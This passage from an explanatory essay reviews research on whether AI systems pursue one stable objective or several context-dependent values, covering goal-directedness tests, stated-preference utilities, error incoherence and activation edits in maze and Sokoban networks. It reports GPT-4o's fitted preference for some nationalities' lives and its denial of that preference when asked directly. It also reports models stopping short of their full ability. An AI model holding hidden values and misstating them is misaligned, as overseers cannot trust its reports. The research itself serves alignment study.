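A mouse might move towards the cheese only 80% of the time because it has a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate skill from effort by defining goal-directedness as

(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score).

In one experiment, researchers gave language models simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall and an instrument that measured height with a typical error of 10%. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. To find out how well each model could measure, they also asked it only to estimate the height of a single block. They then used its errors on that estimate to simulate the towers it would build if it took as much care in the larger task.

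Two blocks chosen at random from five make a tower 15 cm tall on average. If careful measurement would raise the average to 17 cm and the model's towers average 16.5 cm, the model achieves 1.5 cm of the possible 2 cm gain, so its goal-directedness is 1.5/2 = 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks like this one. Every model took fewer measurements when it had to estimate heights as part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the results depend on the model as well as the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but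 not to the level its measuring ability allowed.

A model with a low score may still have an objective. Developers often train models to give short answers and finish quickly, so a model that stops measuring early may be consistently pursuing a goal that isn't in the prompt. A high score is also weak evidence of a stable objective. A model that used its full ability on every task would be a good goal-conditioned policy, but its goal might last no longer than the prompt.

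The results are also somewhat dated. Everitt and colleagues queried the models in March and April 2025, and they could not systematically test models trained to reason at length because those models often made up the environment's responses.

### Consistency of stated preferences

Researchers can look for goals that nobody has put in the prompt by asking a model which of two outcomes it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) with 23 language models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, required the model to answer "A" or "B", and recorded how often it chose each outcome.

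They then fitted a utility to every outcome. In their statistical model, the utility of outcome x varies from one answer to the next around a mean μ_x, with variance σ_x², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

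These utilities fitted larger models' choices better. In the largest models, preferences were cyclic in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

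This is better evidence of a common scale than success at many separate tasks, because the survey includes trade-offs between unrelated outcomes. The office robot with one rule for litter and another for windows could not reliably answer questions about such trade-offs. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

But their averaging can hide the context-dependence an evaluator is looking for. A model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome half the time once the two orders are combined, so it appears indifferent. A model that firmly prefers x under one wording and y under another can produce the same average. The observer who pooled weekdays and weekends made the same mistake. Fitting the utilities to one wording and using them to predict choices under another would test whether the ranking is stable.

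Some evidence suggests that a trained system's objective may not be stable. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the model may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright. They interpret the first result as the model's hidden values and the denial as superficial. The two kinds of question could instead activate different preferences, and the survey alone doesn't favour either reading.

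The choices are also only statements. A ranking expressed in one-letter answers may have little influence on what a model does when it writes software or runs a business. The open-ended questions partly test this, but they still elicit only opinions, and in up to 40% of cases the largest models did not name their highest-ranked option.

### Systematic and scattered errors

A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal should make consistent mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore divide a model's error into two parts:

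error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

Suppose the classroom should be at 19 degrees. One controller always produces 17 degrees, so its squared error of 4 is all bias and its incoherence is 0. Another produces 17 degrees on half of the mornings and 21 on the rest. Its average is correct, so its squared error, also 4, is all variance and its incoherence is 1. A third alternates between 16 and 20, which gives a bias² of 1, a variance of 4 and an incoherence of 0.8.

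Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. Errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. These questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer-than-median reasoning were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent.

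Larger Qwen3 models made less incoherent errors on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate an optimisation algorithm step by step. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks got larger, which suggests that they learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

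Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks had clear correct answers, and they believe the models' training objectives matched those answers well. When developers reward the wrong thing, Hägele and colleagues expect bias to dominate as models become more capable. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the cases in which a system is most likely to have learned a wrong goal.

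Scattered errors can also come from a stable objective. Suppose a model's objective is to fail a multiple-choice test, and it picks at random among the three wrong answers to each question. Under the squared-error version of Hägele and colleagues' measure, a third of its error counts as incoherent, although its objective never changes. Conversely, a model could make one mistake every time it answered the first question and an unrelated mistake every time it answered the second. Its incoherence would be 0, because the measure calculates bias separately for each question. Contextual values could easily produce this pattern.

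Incoherence also depends on how people use a system. Averaging several independent answers divides the variance by the number of answers and doesn't change the bias. If we averaged the third heating controller's results from four independent mornings, without changing the controller, the variance would fall from 4 to 1 and the incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5.

### Moving a target inside a network

None of these tests can show that a system encodes an objective. For that, researchers have to intervene on its internal states.

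Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner. They examined about 5,000 mazes where the network had to choose between the two. Three distances, such as the one from the point of choice to the cheese, predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese".

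An agent with a single objective might also go to the corner when the cheese is far away, if it valued both and disliked long journeys, but its choice should then depend on the number of steps to the cheese. Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance still helped predict the choice when they controlled for the number of steps. Cheese just behind a long wall, for example, is close in a straight line but many steps away. They conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it, which fits a contextual value better than a single objective.

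Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network and found that, at a layer about halfway through, 11 of the 128 channels (grids of activations that roughly correspond to the maze) marked the position of the cheese. They copied these channels' activations from one maze into another. This changed the network's most likely move at the point of choice in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different position in the first maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same position. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations was often enough to send the network to the matching part of the maze.

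This control was only partial. The network sometimes did not go to the edited location, especially if it was far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the actual cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location.

It is also unclear whether the edit changed a goal or a belief. The network may still have been seeking cheese, with only its representation of the cheese's location changed. The heating controller has the same ambiguity. Suppose it stores a target of 19 degrees and a current temperature of 15. Raising the target to 21 makes it start an hour earlier, at four o'clock, and so does lowering the stored temperature to 13. The two edits have the same effect with any heater, because the start time depends only on the difference between the two temperatures.

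Telling them apart requires a second behaviour that depends on the belief but not on the goal. If the controller also had a frost alarm that sounded below 14 degrees, lowering the stored temperature would set it off, but raising the target would not. A comparable test for the maze network would need a second task that depended on the cheese's location, such as avoiding the cheese.

### Changing a plan

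In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found a different kind of internal state in a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and a careless push can make the level impossible to solve. The network is *model-free*, meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of the game to plan with.

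Bush and colleagues trained simple probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and it replaced some that turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five steps, the routes became more accurate.

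Bush and colleagues then edited the routes in 200 specially designed levels, where the player could take a short path or a long one and normally took the short one. They changed the activations to mark the short path as unused and to point the player towards the long one. In another 200 levels, they did the same for a box's route. They counted an edit as successful only if the network solved the level by the longer route.

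| | Edits based on the probes | Random edits of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the long path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Box takes the long route | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. The results are good evidence that the network stores a plan and acts on it. They also show that the network can still solve the puzzle after researchers change its plan, so whatever makes it push boxes onto targets doesn't depend on one particular route.

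Bush and colleagues did not look for a lasting objective in the network or try to change one. A network that plans could have such an objective, but it could instead have several values that apply in different contexts and share the same planning process. Experiments in Sokoban can't distinguish these possibilities, because every level has the same goal.

### Goal representations in a language model

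In a language model, the prompt usually supplies the goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to move through grids to a goal square. They combined behavioural tests with probes of the model's activations.

When Arghal and colleagues rotated or reflected the grid, or swapped the start and the goal, the model's performance did not change significantly. It was less robust to distractions. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this is a simple example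 of a context activating a preference that does not serve the stated goal. Alternatively, the model might have wrongly believed that it needed the key.

Before the model started to reason, a probe could locate the goal to within about two squares on average, even in the largest grids. Arghal and colleagues reassessed the model's mistakes using the decoded maps and found that, on average, 58% of the moves that were suboptimal in the real grid were optimal in the decoded one. They attribute many of these mistakes to an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This comparison helps separate false beliefs from poor pursuit of a goal, but some matches probably occurred by chance, because two of the four possible moves are often optimal in an open grid. The real grid also explained the model's moves better overall than the decoded grid did.

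Arghal and colleagues mostly failed to change the model's moves by editing its activations. Editing a single layer, at the points in the text where the probes had found the map, had no effect. Edits worked only when they covered all layers at once, either where the prompt described the grid or just before the model chose its move. The probes therefore show that the model has information about the goal's location, but not that it uses the representation they found.

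Even if the edit had succeeded, it would have shown only that the model encodes the destination given in the prompt, which could change in the next conversation.

### One objective or several contextual values

In terms of the three senses of having an objective, the tests support different conclusions.

| Positive result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A utility function predicts behaviour | An attributed objective, in the situations observed |
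| The system uses its full ability on a prompted goal | An attributed objective that may last only as long as the prompt |
| Stated preferences fit one ranking | A recoverable ranking of the outcomes in the survey |
| Errors are mostly systematic | Repeatable behaviour, with or without an objective |
| Editing a target's location redirects behaviour | An encoded goal, or an encoded belief about where the target is |
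| Editing a plan redirects behaviour | An encoded plan |

An evaluator would need a combination of results to favour one stable objective over several contextual values as the explanation for a system's behaviour. For example, suppose picking up litter is worth 2 points to the office robot, shutting a window 6 and fixing a burst pipe 12. As before, the robot knows the odds of each problem but can check for only one.

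| Possible problems | Checks for the second when its probability exceeds | Odds at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Litter or window | 1/4 | 1 to 3 |
| Window or pipe | 1/3 | 1 to 2 |
| Litter or pipe | 1/7 | 1 to 6 |

If the robot has a common scale, the first two switching points determine the third, because the odds multiply: 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. A robot with a separate rule for each pair could switch between litter and pipe at a probability of 0.4. It would still rank the pipe above the window and the window above litter, so a search for cycles would not reveal the inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues' lottery questions are a step towards this kind of test, but they all come from one survey.

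The evaluator would then repeat the measurements in other buildings, with differently worded instructions and during other tasks. If the robot has one stable objective, the three switching points should be the same everywhere. If its values depend on context, the points should move with features that don't affect what the outcomes are worth, as the maze network's choices did with the straight-line distance to the cheese. The evaluator has to decide beforehand which features don't affect that worth, because if windows really do matter more during exams, a robot with a single objective should also change its priorities then.

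Lastly, the evaluator would look for an internal state that represents the value of fixing the pipe, and halve that value. If the robot values all three tasks on one scale, the switching point between litter and pipe should move from 1/7 to 1/4, and the one between window and pipe from 1/3 to 1/2, in every context. The switching point between litter and window should stay the same. So should the robot's predictions of where pipes will burst, since otherwise the edit may have changed a belief. If only one of the two switching points moves, the robot probably stores a separate rule for that comparison. If both move, but only in the building where the evaluator found the state, the robot probably has a contextual value.
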